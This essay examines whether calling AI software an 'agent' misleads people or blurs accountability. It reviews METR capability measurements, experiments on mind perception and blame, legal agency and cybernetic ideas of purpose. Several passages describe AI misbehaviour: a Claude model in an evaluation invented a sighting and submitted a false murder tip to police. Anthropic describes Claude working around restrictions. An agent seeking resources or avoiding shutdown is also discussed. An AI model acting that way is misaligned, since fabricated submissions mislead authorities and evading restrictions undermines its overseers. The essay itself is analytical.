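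**Self-modification.** Language-model agents don't ordinarily rewrite their own parameters, but they do a growing share of the work of building their successors. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied this at the AI company Anthropic. Its main finding, as summarised in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), is that capabilities there are advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's own research work probably accounts for most of the increase. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

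If the estimate is right, AI is improving AI much as Drexler expected, through a development process in which one system helps make another. That weakens the idea of a program editing itself in secret. It is less reassuring about the speed of progress, because progress can accelerate just as much either way.

**Continuous existence.** *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a METR page, defines the organization's best-known measure, the time horizon, by how long a task takes a human expert. An agent with a 50% horizon of 20 hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take an expert 20 hours, but it might need much less time itself. It would be easy to misread that figure as meaning that the agent stays awake for 20 hours. In March 2025, the leading models could complete software tasks about an hour long. METR's original plot showed that length doubling every four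 months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added tasks that would take people far longer and reports that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

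Longer tasks require information to last, since an agent with no record of its first ten steps would keep repeating them, but they don't require a continuous process. The software can save the transcript halfway through, stop, and resume a week later, possibly on a different computer. Drexler expects demand for lasting memory to grow as tasks get more complex, but sees no practical use for a "self" that tries to preserve itself.

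The horizon also varies widely by type of task. In January, METR (2026) reported that horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software and research tasks, and that one model's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes. The November update included tasks that call for judgment. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. A person who can do expert programming can usually make coffee too, so a long horizon is a misleading measure of general, human-like competence.

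The assumption that agents have goals in the wider world matters most for instrumental convergence. METR's measure is relevant here but doesn't settle the question. A system that can finish a long expert task can select a long series of steps towards one result and recover when some of them fail. Alexander's superintelligent translation app, which only maps an input to an output, is therefore a poor model for such a system. But the measure shows only what an agent can achieve when given a task, not that it seeks anything once the task is over.

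How much an agent gains from acquiring resources or avoiding shutdown depends heavily on its task. A coding agent that only has to fix one bug has little to gain from more computing power or from preventing its own shutdown next month. But suppose its user tells it to make as much money as possible and leaves it running. If the agent actually chooses its actions by their effect on the total, the paperclip argument applies to it, whether or not it is an individual, learns from experience or has anything like a human mind.

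## What experiments show about describing AI as an agent

The claim that the word "agent" misleads the public is true only if calling a system an agent makes people attribute more of a mind to it, and this in turn affects, for example, how much they trust the system, whom they blame for its mistakes or how much they fear it.

### How people rate the minds of machines

*Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability* (2026) defines mind perception as seeing something as having mental capacities, such as the ability to think, desire, feel or suffer. Psychologists often rate it on two separate scales. "Agency" in their sense covers planning and acting, while "experience" covers sensations and feelings. An agent in the textbook sense can still get a very low agency score, because the score measures what people believe about it.

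Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025), in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, asked 975 people in the US to rate a selection of 26 entities, including 14 AI systems. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how far each entity could make plans and work towards goals, exercise self-control, feel pain and feel pleasure. (*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of mock jurors, uses the same four questions.) Cicero, which plays the board game Diplomacy, had the highest agency score of the AI systems, about the same as a chicken's. For pain and pleasure, ChatGPT scored about the same as a rock, although 10% of people in an earlier national survey that Ladak and colleagues cite believed it was sentient. Most people seem to start with a low estimate of what AI systems feel, so a misleading word could raise it a lot.

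People also see minds in things without verbal prompting. Nearly all viewers of Heider and Simmel's film described its two triangles and a disc as characters who chase, fight or hide. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2026) cites a later study in which people attributed more sentience after watching goal-directed figures move on a screen. Someone who watches a coding agent open files, run tests and revise its work might therefore see a mind in it, whatever its maker calls it. To measure the effect of a word, an experimenter has to keep the system's behaviour the same in every version.

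### An art program as tool or artist

In 2018, Christie's sold a computer-generated portrait, *Edmond de Belamy*, for $432,500. The art collective that printed and sold it kept the money, and a programmer whose code the collective had apparently reused got none. The publicity gave much of the credit to the algorithm. *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (Epstein, Levine and colleagues, 2020) used the case to study how people divide credit and responsibility between an AI system and the humans around it.

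In the first study, all participants read about the same art-making system. Half then learned that the picture had sold for a record sum, and the other half learned that it had violated copyright. Participants who rated the system above the median for human-likeness gave it an average responsibility rating of 4.75 out of 7, compared with 3.03 for the rest. This is only a correlation, because the experimenters didn't vary how human-like the system seemed.

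The second study, with 320 participants recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, did control it. One group read about ImageBrush, "a tool that humans use to make art", which executes simple commands from an artist named Alice. The other read about SARA, a neural network that "creatively plans and envisions new artworks" with minor help from Alice. Epstein and colleagues found that participants saw SARA as more human-like than ImageBrush and assigned it more responsibility. Participants also assigned less responsibility to Alice when she worked with SARA, and more to the technologist who created the software. The same pattern appeared when they divided up the money or the fine.

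The test statistics imply that readers rated SARA about 0.3 standard deviations more human-like than ImageBrush. At that size, the average reader of the SARA version gave a higher rating than about 62% of those who read about ImageBrush. The effects on responsibility were between 0.3 and 0.4 standard deviations.

Although the researchers call the SARA version the "Agent Condition", the word "agent" doesn't appear in it. Alice also only helps with the artwork in the SARA version, whereas she plans it in the other, so readers had good reason to give her less credit. To measure how human-like the system seemed, the researchers asked, among other things, how far it had planned the artwork, but readers of the SARA version had just been told that it did. Epstein and colleagues acknowledge that they changed both the system's behaviour and the language describing it, and can't say which caused the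 results.

### An assistant that changes its own goals

The largest effects come from experiments by Pauketat and colleagues, who told participants about Corion, an imaginary "smart artificial assistant" that does calculations and summarises information. In the first experiment, 254 US adults each read one of two descriptions of Corion. In one, Corion "cannot turn themselves on ever" and stays off until someone needs a calculation. In the other, Corion can turn itself on at any time, and once did so when a breeze cooled the room, then stopped calculating to read about wind and heat.

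Participants rated the autonomous Corion about 28 points higher on a 100-point scale of mind (1.47 standard deviations) and about 30 points higher on a scale of sentience (1.30 standard deviations). A difference of 1.47 standard deviations means that the average reader of the autonomous version attributed more mind to Corion than about 93% of the other group did.

The effect on mind is unsurprising, because the two Corions have different abilities. The mind scale covers thinking as well as feeling, and a system that chooses its own goals plausibly does more of what people call thinking. The effect on sentience is more relevant to the charge of anthropomorphism, because participants inferred feelings from a list of facts about autonomy that didn't mention pain or emotion.

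That inference was weaker when participants were told whether Corion could feel. In the third and fourth experiments, which had 741 and 1,451 participants, Pauketat and colleagues also described Corion either as having sensations and moods or as having none. The effect of autonomy on perceived sentience fell to about 0.25 standard deviations in both experiments, while its effect on perceived mind was still 0.7 to 0.8. Participants in the first experiment had probably guessed at Corion's sentience because the description didn't mention it. A company that wants to call its product autonomous could therefore prevent much of the misunderstanding by adding a sentence about what the product can't feel.

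The fourth experiment also removed the explicit labels for autonomy and sentience but kept the descriptions of what Corion could do. The results for perceived mind and sentience hardly changed. This is indirect evidence that the descriptions mattered more than the labels. A direct test would have randomly assigned people within one experiment to see the labels or not.

Describing Corion as autonomous also made AI in general seem slightly more harmful, by 0.28 standard deviations in the first experiment and about 0.1 in the fourth. The description had no detectable effect on support for banning advanced AI in any of the three experiments that tested this.

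### The same product in human and mechanical language

In *From “AI” to Probabilistic Automation*, Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024) tried to change the language without changing the facts. They wrote two descriptions of each of 16 fictitious products, one in human-like language and one in plainer language, and paired similar products, such as two drones or two tutoring apps. For each of the eight pairs, the 954 participants read about one product in human-like language and the other in plainer language, then chose the one they would trust more.

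The researchers tested four kinds of human-like language, and the kind they called "Agency" comes closest to describing something as an agent. In the Agency version, a self-driving truck "always chooses the most optimal route", while in the plainer version it "is always sent along the most optimal route". Similarly, a budgeting app monitors a user's spending in the first version and "is programmed to monitor" it in the second.

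When participants thought of themselves as users, they picked the product described in human-like language 2,544 times and the one described in plainer language 2,441 times, a split of 51% to 49%. Treating each choice as independent gives a margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points, so a large overall preference is unlikely. The result was almost the same when participants judged which product would work better for users in general.

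In the second of the two studies, people favoured "Agency" language in 55% of personal choices when it described recommendation apps and personal assistants. They had also preferred the human-like descriptions of these products in the first study, where the language was about thinking and knowing. When "Agency" language described vehicles and drones in the first study, people favoured it in only 47% of personal choices. The figure across both studies is 51%. Inie and colleagues conclude that the type of product, in combination with the language, matters more than human-like language alone.

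The plainer descriptions still contained some human terms. In both descriptions of the truck, for example, it "never" gets "tired or distracted". Removing such terms can also mislead people. One participant trusted an email app "more than any AI" after reading that it used "automatic pattern matching", the researchers' plainer phrase for artificial intelligence.

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), Hou, Hao and colleagues used much longer texts. Participants read seven or eight pages about either language models or recommendation systems, adapted from news articles, press releases and white papers. One version of the language model text said that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", and the other said that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". A separate group read articles about catastrophic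 risks from AI. Before and after reading, participants answered questions about responsibility for harms, loss of human control, the replacement of workers, safety testing and AI's effect on society. After exclusions, 815 people remained in the sample.

The researchers analysed the answers with Bayes factors, which compare how probable the data are under two hypotheses and so can distinguish evidence of no effect from inconclusive data. With the two technologies combined, the evidence favoured no difference between human-like and plainer language on 12 of 13 outcomes and was inconclusive on the other. For language models alone, the evidence favoured no difference on seven outcomes, was inconclusive on five, and weakly supported an effect on whether people expected AI to match human teachers.

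The articles about danger did change some views. The data were about 147,000 times as likely if readers' opinions of AI's effect on society had shifted as if they had not. For confidence in safety testing, the ratio was about 37. Hou and colleagues included the group that read these articles to show that reading can change people's views within one session, which makes the lack of an effect from human-like language more informative.

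But the check works better for some outcomes than for others. Even the articles about danger had no clear effect on whether people feared losing control of AI, and the evidence favoured no change in how much responsibility they assigned to users and developers. These opinions may be hard to change with any text in a single session. The result for safety testing is also less certain, because participants answered different questions on that topic before and after reading. This matters less for the comparison between human-like and plainer language, since both groups answered the same questions at each stage.

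### Changing only the name

Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2021), in *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, came closer to testing the effect of a single word. They gave each of 397 people one of ten terms, including "algorithm", "computer program", "robot" and "artificial intelligence", and no other information about the system. Participants rated statements such as "[the term] is complex" and "[the term] has intentions".

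In a second study, 622 people read a short story in which a system, or in one version a human manager, either assigned maintenance work in a factory or evaluated a customer-service employee. The study used six of the ten terms for the system, and only the name of the decision-maker changed. Every version said that the decision was made "autonomously without human intervention", so a "computer program" was described as just as autonomous as a "robot".

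Langer and colleagues found that the term used for a system affected how people perceived it, such as how complex it seemed, and how they evaluated it, such as how much they trusted it, even when the facts about it stayed the same. People with a greater affinity for technology were less inclined to attribute human characteristics to the systems, whatever the term.

This is the right kind of experiment to test the charge against "agent", but "agent" wasn't one of the ten terms. The results for "robot" or "artificial intelligence" can't be assumed to apply to it, because those words have their own associations from films and news reports. The first study also had only about 40 people per term, so a comparison between two terms has a good chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least 0.6 standard deviations. That is about twice the effect the whole SARA story had on how human-like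 the system seemed.

A newer trial tested the label "employee". Its registration, *AI Framing and Review Behavior*, lists researchers from Boston University and the BCG Henderson Institute and gives January 2026 as the date. According to HRD's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, each manager had 20 minutes to review five documents containing errors. The researchers told one group that an AI tool had produced the documents, another that an AI employee named ALEX-3 had, and a third that a human employee named Alex had. Alex and ALEX-3 both reported to the manager.

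About 23% of the 1,261 managers worked at organisations that already had AI agents on their org charts. In this group, those who thought the work came from ALEX-3 caught 16% fewer errors than those who thought it came from an AI tool, and they asked for further review 44% more often. They also shifted accountability from themselves towards the AI, according to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Adding AI to the Org Chart*. The researchers found little evidence of an effect among the other managers.

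BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026) reports that managers found 18% fewer errors when the AI was described as an employee, but it doesn't mention that the effect was concentrated in one group. That group had about 290 people, or fewer than 100 for each description. The researchers also couldn't randomly assign managers to organisations, so the managers who responded to the label may have differed from the others in ways unrelated to organisational charts.

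The trial measured what people did, which is more useful than asking how much they trust a system. But HRD wrongly says that only one detail changed. ALEX-3 had a name and a place in the hierarchy as well as a job title, and any of these could have affected the managers.

The results also don't fit the idea that "employee" simply made people treat the software as a person. MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy notes that managers checked most carefully when they thought a human had done the work, so treating ALEX-3 like a human should have made them more careful. Perhaps they thought of an AI employee as responsible for its work, as a person would be, but less likely to make mistakes. The trial's registered outcomes cover error detection, requests for help, confidence and attitudes to AI, but include no measure of perceived mind that could test this explanation.

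### Why the results seem to conflict

These experiments conflict less than their headlines suggest, because the researchers changed different things and measured different outcomes.

| Study | What changed | What people judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epstein and colleagues | The system's role, its name and the language | Responsibility and credit | Moderate shifts |
| Pauketat and colleagues, first experiment | Facts about what the system can do | Mind and sentience | Large increases |
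| Inie and colleagues | Four or five phrases in a short description | Which product to trust | No overall preference |
| Hou and colleagues | Phrases throughout several pages | Opinions about AI | Little or no effect |
| Langer and colleagues | One term | Properties, trust and fairness | Some effects |
| *AI Framing and Review Behavior* | Job title, name and reporting line | Errors in documents | An effect in one subgroup |

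Readers responded most strongly when a description changed the system's stated abilities and the questions were about that same system, and least when the facts stayed the same and the questions were about AI in general. For example, reading that a language model "thinks" may not give someone a new reason to expect it to replace doctors.

Trust is also a poor measure of how much mind people attribute to a system. One person might trust a budgeting app more because it seems intelligent, while another trusts it less because it seems to have a will of its own. If these reactions balanced out, average trust would stay the same even though the language had affected nearly everyone. Inie and colleagues measured trust and Hou and colleagues measured opinions, but neither team asked how much of a mind the system seemed to have. Their results are good evidence against a large immediate effect on trust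 or opinions. They don't rule out the first part of the claim, that human-like language makes people attribute more mind to a system.

### How to test the word "agent"

None of these experiments replaced "agent" with another word in an otherwise identical text. An experimenter could do so with a description of a coding system that reads a bug report, edits files and runs tests. One group would read about an "AI agent", another about an "AI program" and a third about an "AI tool". Half of each group would read that the system asks for approval before each edit, and the other half that it works unsupervised. The experimenter could then compare the effect of the word with the effect of a real difference in autonomy, and see whether the word matters mainly when readers know little about the system.

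Researchers should ask separately whether the system can plan and whether it can feel. If "agent" makes people more likely to say the system can work towards a goal, they may simply have learned what companies now mean by the term, and they would be right about this system. But if it makes them more likely to say the system feels pain, they have inferred something from the word that the description doesn't support.

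Participants could also predict what the system would do in situations the experimenter has already tested, such as whether it would keep working after the bug was fixed or ask for permission before deleting a file. If people who read "agent" made worse predictions than people who read "program", the word would have misled them. If they made better predictions, the word would have been useful, even if it also raised their ratings of the system's mind.

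To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, such an experiment would need about 390 people for each of the two words it compared. For an effect of 0.1, it would need about 1,570 per word. It should also describe several systems, since Inie and colleagues found that preferences varied by product.

Hou and colleagues leave open the possibility that hearing about "AI agents" every day for years has an effect that one session can't reveal. A software company could test this by randomly assigning new customers to see either "agent" or "program" throughout its product, then comparing how carefully the two groups check the software's work after six months.

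## What the word does to responsibility, and proposed replacements

Calling software an "agent" could do harm by drawing attention away from the people who build and use it, even if the word never made anyone see a mind in the software. Critics in law and policy make this argument about accountability, which needs different evidence from the claim about perceived minds.

### How people drop out of the sentence

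The argument is that "agent" suggests something that acts on its own, so writers make it the subject of sentences such as "the agent approved the loan" or "the agent deleted the files." These sentences are complete without mentioning the people who built, configured or decided to use the software. If such a sentence appears in a statute, contract or incident report, a reader can't tell from it who had to test the software or who must pay when the software fails.

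Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026) applies this reasoning to policy documents. The phrase "AI makes a decision" merges the software producing an output with an institution acting on it. Suppose a program gives a benefits claim a fraud score of 0.81, and the benefits office stops payment on every claim that scores above 0.8. Saying "the AI stopped the payment" leaves out that someone chose that threshold and someone chose to stop payments without a further check.

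Brookings would reserve "decide" for the human or institutional act that has legal or material effects. A legislator could replace "AI verifies identity" with a sentence that identifies the contractor using a face-matching algorithm, the developer that trained it, the training data, and the threshold for a match.

Bender and Inie (2026), in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, make a similar complaint about journalism and everyday speech. They object to treating an automated system "as an agent in its own right" and give "ChatGPT helps the students" as one example. That sentence doesn't contain the word "agent", so dropping the word would not end the habit of describing systems this way.

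The weakest step in the argument is the last, that vague sentences lead to vague duties. Colorado's 2026 law on automated decisions covers technology that "materially" influences a decision, which makes the technology sound like the actor. But *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* explains that the law divides fault among developers and deployers in discrimination cases. Brookings also notes that many state laws already name who must test, disclose and monitor, and expects better wording to help only "at the margin".

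### Legal agents and electronic agents

In law, calling something an agent usually implies that it acts for someone else, the principal. The principal generally answers for what the agent does within its authority. Employers answer for employees in much the same way. In one Pennsylvania case, a jury assigned an employee 19% of the fault for an injury and the employer 45%. The court added the two shares, and the total of 64% put the employer above the state's 60% threshold for being liable for the whole award.

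The employee in that case had a mind and made choices, and the employer still had to pay. So a company can still be responsible for what its deployed system does, even if people say the system chose to do it.

Software can't be an agent in the full legal sense because it isn't a legal person and can't consent to act for anyone. US electronic-commerce law still uses the term "electronic agent". The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every state has adopted, defines it as a computer program or other automated means that someone uses to initiate an action or respond to electronic records without review by an individual. The drafters' official comment calls such a program a tool of the person who uses it, and says that person is generally responsible for the results because a tool has no will of its own.

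Under the act, two such programs can form a contract even if no human knew about the particular deal. The federal E-Sign Act of 2000 also recognises these contracts, provided that the program's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind. An office whose purchasing program orders paper can't get out of the contract merely because no employee placed the order.

For contracts, this sense of "agent" directs responsibility back to people, because the definition includes a user. It helps less when software injures someone, or when the user and the maker blame each other. A court could treat the software like an employee or like a product. If it is treated like an employee, the deployer takes on the software's whole share of fault. Under strict product liability, a victim doesn't have to prove that the company was careless. The European Union applies that rule to AI products released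 on or after 9 December 2026.

The full legal sense of "agent" could even help a company escape responsibility. A principal is usually not bound when an agent exceeds its authority, so a company might argue that its software was an agent that did so. That argument would be harder to make about a tool.

### A false tip, told three ways

On 18 July 2026, the Philadelphia police's website for unsolved murders received a false tip from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's language models. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had given the model the task of "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages". One of those pages had a form for tips about a killing.

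Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's account of the model's instructions. They prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions". The model wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the page contained no description. The tip went to spam, and no investigator received it.

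The sentence *Claude Haiku 4.5 invented a sighting and submitted it to the police* describes this event accurately, with the model as its subject. Readers can tell from it that no employee wrote the tip, and engineers can tell that they should look at the model, which might do something similar on another site. But the sentence leaves out the test and the company, as does a headline in the police trade press, *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (2026).

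With the company as the subject, the sentence might read *Anthropic sent the police a false murder tip and didn't notice for ten weeks.* This version makes clear whom the police can complain to. It also includes the delay, which doesn't fit naturally in the first version because checking the logs was never the model's job. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) dates the discovery to 28 September, 72 days after the tip, and Anthropic told the police nine days later. But a reader could easily conclude from this wording that somebody at Anthropic chose to lie to the police, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that.

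A third version makes the test the subject: *A test on live webpages, with working forms and no rule against submitting them, produced a false murder tip.* This version is the most useful for preventing a repeat, and Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring works. But the sentence leaves out who designed the test and what the model contributed. A model could have summarised the same page instead, or filled in the form without sending it.

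Anthropic's report *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists a category of cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form "when it should not have". There was no rule about forms, though the phrase might suggest that the model broke one. Anthropic attributes most of the behaviour in the report to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping, but that explanation doesn't obviously fit the tip.

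Changing "AI agent" to "AI program" in the headline would still leave out Anthropic, while adding "in Anthropic test" would name the company and keep the word "agent". The omission comes more from the choice of what to include than from the noun. The police placed the duty on technology companies, saying they must prevent their systems from submitting false information, and called the delay "unacceptable". But the police had heard from Anthropic directly, unlike someone who saw only the headline.

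### Who gets the blame in experiments

In *Blaming the Machine*, 199 people in the US acted as jurors in four invented cases of harm involving generative AI. They divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the system, the person who used it and the AI system. About 36% assigned some fault to the AI in at least one case. Critics of the word "agent" fear reactions like that of one participant, who gave a system 65% of the fault for deleting a business's data because it hadn't checked with anyone first, and who saw no reason to blame the company separately.

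The researchers then explained that an AI system can't bear legal fault and asked everyone to divide the fault again. Three participants had started with identical figures for one case and ended up with very different ones:

| | Victim | Company | User | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| One participant's revision | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Another's | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
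| The last one's | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

If the victim had lost $100,000 and the award fell in proportion to the victim's own fault, the victim would receive $90,000 under the original 10% and $75,000 under the revision in the bottom row.

In 73% of the responses that had blamed the AI, the victim or the user took on some of the AI's share. Much of this was rescaling, as in the third row, where everyone's share grew by about the same proportion. After allowing for rescaling, the figure was 27%, so blaming a machine can cost a person money, at least in a simulated trial.

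The study gives much less support to the idea that people blame AI because they see a mind in it. Participants who thought the AI systems they used were better at planning, or more able to feel, blamed the AI in the cases only slightly more (correlations of 0.12 and 0.11), and the true correlations could be zero. The questionnaire also listed the AI system as a possible culprit, which may have encouraged people to blame it. Nobody tested whether the word "agent" made a difference.

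*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports that people held an employee more responsible for a harmful mistake when the employee's teammate was an AI system rather than another employee. In four studies with 1,801 participants in total, people read about a two-member bank team that had made a mistake such as discriminating against loan applicants. They divided responsibility between the two members on a 100-point scale and assigned the employee roughly 7 to 14 points more when the other member was an AI. They did so even when they had to imagine being that employee.

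This seems to be because people saw the AI as less free to act. Perceived autonomy statistically accounted for a little under half of the effect in the study that measured it. Nyilasy and colleagues tested perceived mind in another study and found that it did not explain the effect.

These results count against the simple prediction that people hold humans less responsible when an AI is involved. They don't show how much responsibility people would assign to the bank or the software's maker, because the scale covered only the two team members. Accountability may also fail when an employee takes the blame for software that someone else built and chose. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

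The word could also matter if the explanation based on autonomy is right. If "agent" made the software seem more autonomous, people might hold the employee less responsible, though it isn't obvious whom they would hold more responsible instead. In the earlier experiment on an art program, describing the program as a creative artist rather than a tool shifted responsibility towards the technologist who had made it.

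### "Tool", "clanker" and other substitutes

The programmer Armin Ronacher dislikes "agent" because in everyday use an agent represents someone and can take the blame. Ronacher argues in the 2026 blog post *Clanker* that you are at fault if a coding tool deletes your database, and that if it floods someone's project with unwanted messages, you did that with a machine.

"Tool" works well when the person using the software controls it and understands the risks. In the Philadelphia case, Anthropic was both maker and user, so calling the system a tool would have directed attention to the right company. But if a customer buys a coding system with a hidden defect, "tool" directs attention to the customer. Williams and Tobin-Miyaji (2026), in *A New Year's Resolution for Everyone*, written for the Electronic Privacy Information Center, prefer "product", which directs it to the developer. "Tool"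 may also make people picture something that stays still until they pick it up, which doesn't fit software that can submit forms with nobody watching.

"Clanker" is a mocking science-fiction word for a robot. Ronacher adopted it to create distance from the machine and keep readers from thinking of it as a person, but some heard a slur, which made them think of an oppressed person. Ronacher rejects the comparison because a machine can't be a victim of racism, but concedes that others use the word in jokes that replay slavery and segregation with robots in place of Black people. Ronacher is willing to give up the word if that meaning takes over.

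Bender and Inie use "probabilistic automation" for the systems usually sold as AI. The phrase doesn't suggest a mind, but it covers both a spam filter and a coding agent, so it hides the difference that a buyer or a security officer most needs to know about. It also leaves out the people behind the system. "Probabilistic automation sends fake tip to police" omits Anthropic just as the original headline did. Williams and Tobin-Miyaji recommend replacing "The chatbot changed its mind" with "The chatbot produced inconsistent outputs". This removes the suggestion of a mind, but the chatbot is still the subject, so the people are still left out.

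A better proposal is to name the function. Bender and Inie suggest describing what people use a system to do, often with its input and output, and asking what it is "good for" instead of what it is "good at". Brookings similarly recommends verbs such as "classify", "score" and "rank". "The bank uses a program that scores loan applications" is short enough for a headline, and it names the responsible party and the function without implying that the program has a mind.

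Naming the function is harder when a system does many things. A coding agent would become "a program in which a language model edits files and runs commands", which is accurate but too long to repeat in every sentence. A writer could give the description once and then say "agent". Naming the function also fails when the software does something nobody wanted. No one was using Claude to report murder sightings, so a description of its intended use would not have led readers to expect the tip. In such cases, writers need a way to describe what a system tends to do, whatever its purpose.

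### Are people fooled?

Defenders of ordinary usage reply that people talk this way about many machines without being misled. For example, a driver who says that the car is refusing to start still calls a mechanic.

Deroy (2023), in *The Ethics of Terminology*, examines this kind of defence of the phrase "trustworthy AI". Deroy accepts that "I trust my car" usually means only that I rely on it, but holds expert committees and public institutions to a higher standard than drivers. Deroy considers several ways these bodies could justify using a human term and finds most of them weak.

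People who call AI "trustworthy" might say that the term is accurate, or soon will be. Deroy answers that philosophers don't agree that AI has the benevolence or moral understanding that trustworthiness requires, and that no reliable forecast says it will. They might also say that the term matches how the public already thinks, just as officials often speak of "drugs" and "alcohol" separately although alcohol is a drug. But the evidence on public thinking is mixed, since people readily credit robots with planning but much less with experience. A legal justification is stronger, because corporations can be legal persons without being human. Even then, Deroy says, a document should state that "trust" is meant only in that limited sense, and the benefits of the legal fiction should outweigh its risks.

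The case against calling AI "trustworthy" doesn't easily apply to "agent". Deroy sets aside minimal, goal-directed agency as a grey area. The textbook sense of "agent" requires only sensing and acting, so it describes AI systems accurately, while "trustworthy" does not.

Deroy also suggests that "fooled" and "not fooled" may be too crude as categories. Someone may agree that a driverless car made a mistake, that mistakes require intentions and that the car has no intentions, without noticing that these can't all be true. They have learned the accepted way to talk about the car but haven't connected it to their other beliefs. They might correctly tell a researcher whether the car has a mind and still reason badly about who should have prevented a crash.

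The comparison with cars is also weaker for software that writes in the first person. Williams and Tobin-Miyaji describe a mother who asked ChatGPT to "self-report what went wrong" after her son's conversations with it became delusional. ChatGPT produced a long text in the language of self-reflection, which they argue gave no real insight into what had happened. They accept that most adults know a chatbot isn't human. If she was misled, it was probably by what the software wrote and how its makers had designed it, and a different name for the product would have helped little.

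The accountability argument holds even if nobody believes that a scoring program has a mind. An official who knows it doesn't can still write "the system rejected your claim" because that is easier than naming the person who set the threshold.

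## Describing goal-directed systems without human psychology

When a program does something nobody wanted, an engineer needs to describe what it tends to bring about, preferably without first deciding whether it has a mind. Since the 1940s, researchers have proposed ways to do this for goal-directed systems, meaning systems that tend to bring about a certain outcome from varied starting points and despite disturbances, whatever their inner workings. The simplest proposal requires only an error signal. Others require a ranking of outcomes, a list of possible goals, or the ability to experiment on the system.

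A household thermostat is a good test case, because its workings are simple and few people think it has a mind. Suppose one is set to 20 degrees and follows McCarthy's rule, turning the heat on at 19 degrees and off at 21.

### Purpose as error correction

Purpose had a poor reputation in science in the early 1940s, mainly because it seemed to require a future goal to cause a present action. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, avoided this difficulty by defining one kind of purposeful behaviour as behaviour controlled by negative feedback. A system with negative feedback responds to the difference between its present state and a goal state, and its response tends to shrink that difference:

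error = target − current reading

According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the essay grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's attempt to build an anti-aircraft predictor, a device that forecast where a plane would be when a shell arrived.

Rosenblueth and colleagues' account is easy to apply to a thermostat, although they don't mention one. If the thermostat is set to 20 degrees and an open window cools the room to 17, the error is 3 degrees and the heat comes on. The switch responds to the present reading, so no future event has to cause the response. A heater on a timer runs for an hour every morning however warm the room is. It may keep the same room comfortable on most days, but no signal from the room corrects it.

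On this account, a machine made for a purpose does not necessarily behave purposefully. A clock's movement isn't directed at any final condition, and a gun can be fired at random. A torpedo that steers by signals from its target, however, is "intrinsically purposeful" because the goal plays a part in how it works. Rosenblueth and colleagues also count some behaviour as purposeful without feedback along the way, such as a snake's strike at a frog, which is probably too fast for the snake to correct midway.

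Feedback can also increase the error. Suppose a controller reads the temperature once an hour and changes it by k times the error, so that each error is (1 − k) times the previous one. If k is 0.5, an initial error of 4 degrees shrinks to 2, 1 and 0.5. If k is 2.5, the errors are 4, −6, 9 and −13.5, and the temperature swings further from the target each time. Rosenblueth and colleagues noticed the same pattern in patients with disease of the cerebellum, whose hands swing more and more widely as they bring a glass of water to their mouths. They suggested that the cerebellum's main function is to control this kind of feedback. A model of a machine helped explain a human movement, which is the reverse of anthropomorphism.

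They also separated systems that predict from systems that don't. An amoeba follows whatever it is reacting to, while a cat runs towards the place where the mouse will be. An ordinary thermostat is like the amoeba, but one that starts heating at five so that the house will be warm by seven is more like the cat.

Rosenblueth and colleagues defined purposeful behaviour as behaviour that "may be interpreted" as directed to a goal. They admitted that the phrase "may be interpreted" is vague, and said that the concept of purpose is based on our awareness of acting voluntarily. The idea therefore came from human experience, although the error formula does not refer to it. An observer still has to choose which variable counts as the target. The formula also provides no common unit for comparing a thermostat, whose errors are in degrees, with a chess program.

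### How unlikely was the outcome?

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed such a unit. In *Measuring Optimization Power* (Yudkowsky, 2008), he defines optimisation power by how small a target a process has hit:

optimisation power = −log₂(share of possible outcomes ranked at least as high as the one achieved)

The result is in bits, and each extra bit means the target is half as large. The calculation needs a ranking of the outcomes and a weight for each one, representing how likely it would be without optimisation.

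The two-square vacuum world has eight possible states, and both squares are clean in two of them. If states are ranked by the number of clean squares, a machine that leaves both clean has exerted −log₂(2/8) = 2 bits of optimisation. A machine that leaves one square dirty has exerted about 0.4 bits, since six of the eight states are at least that good.

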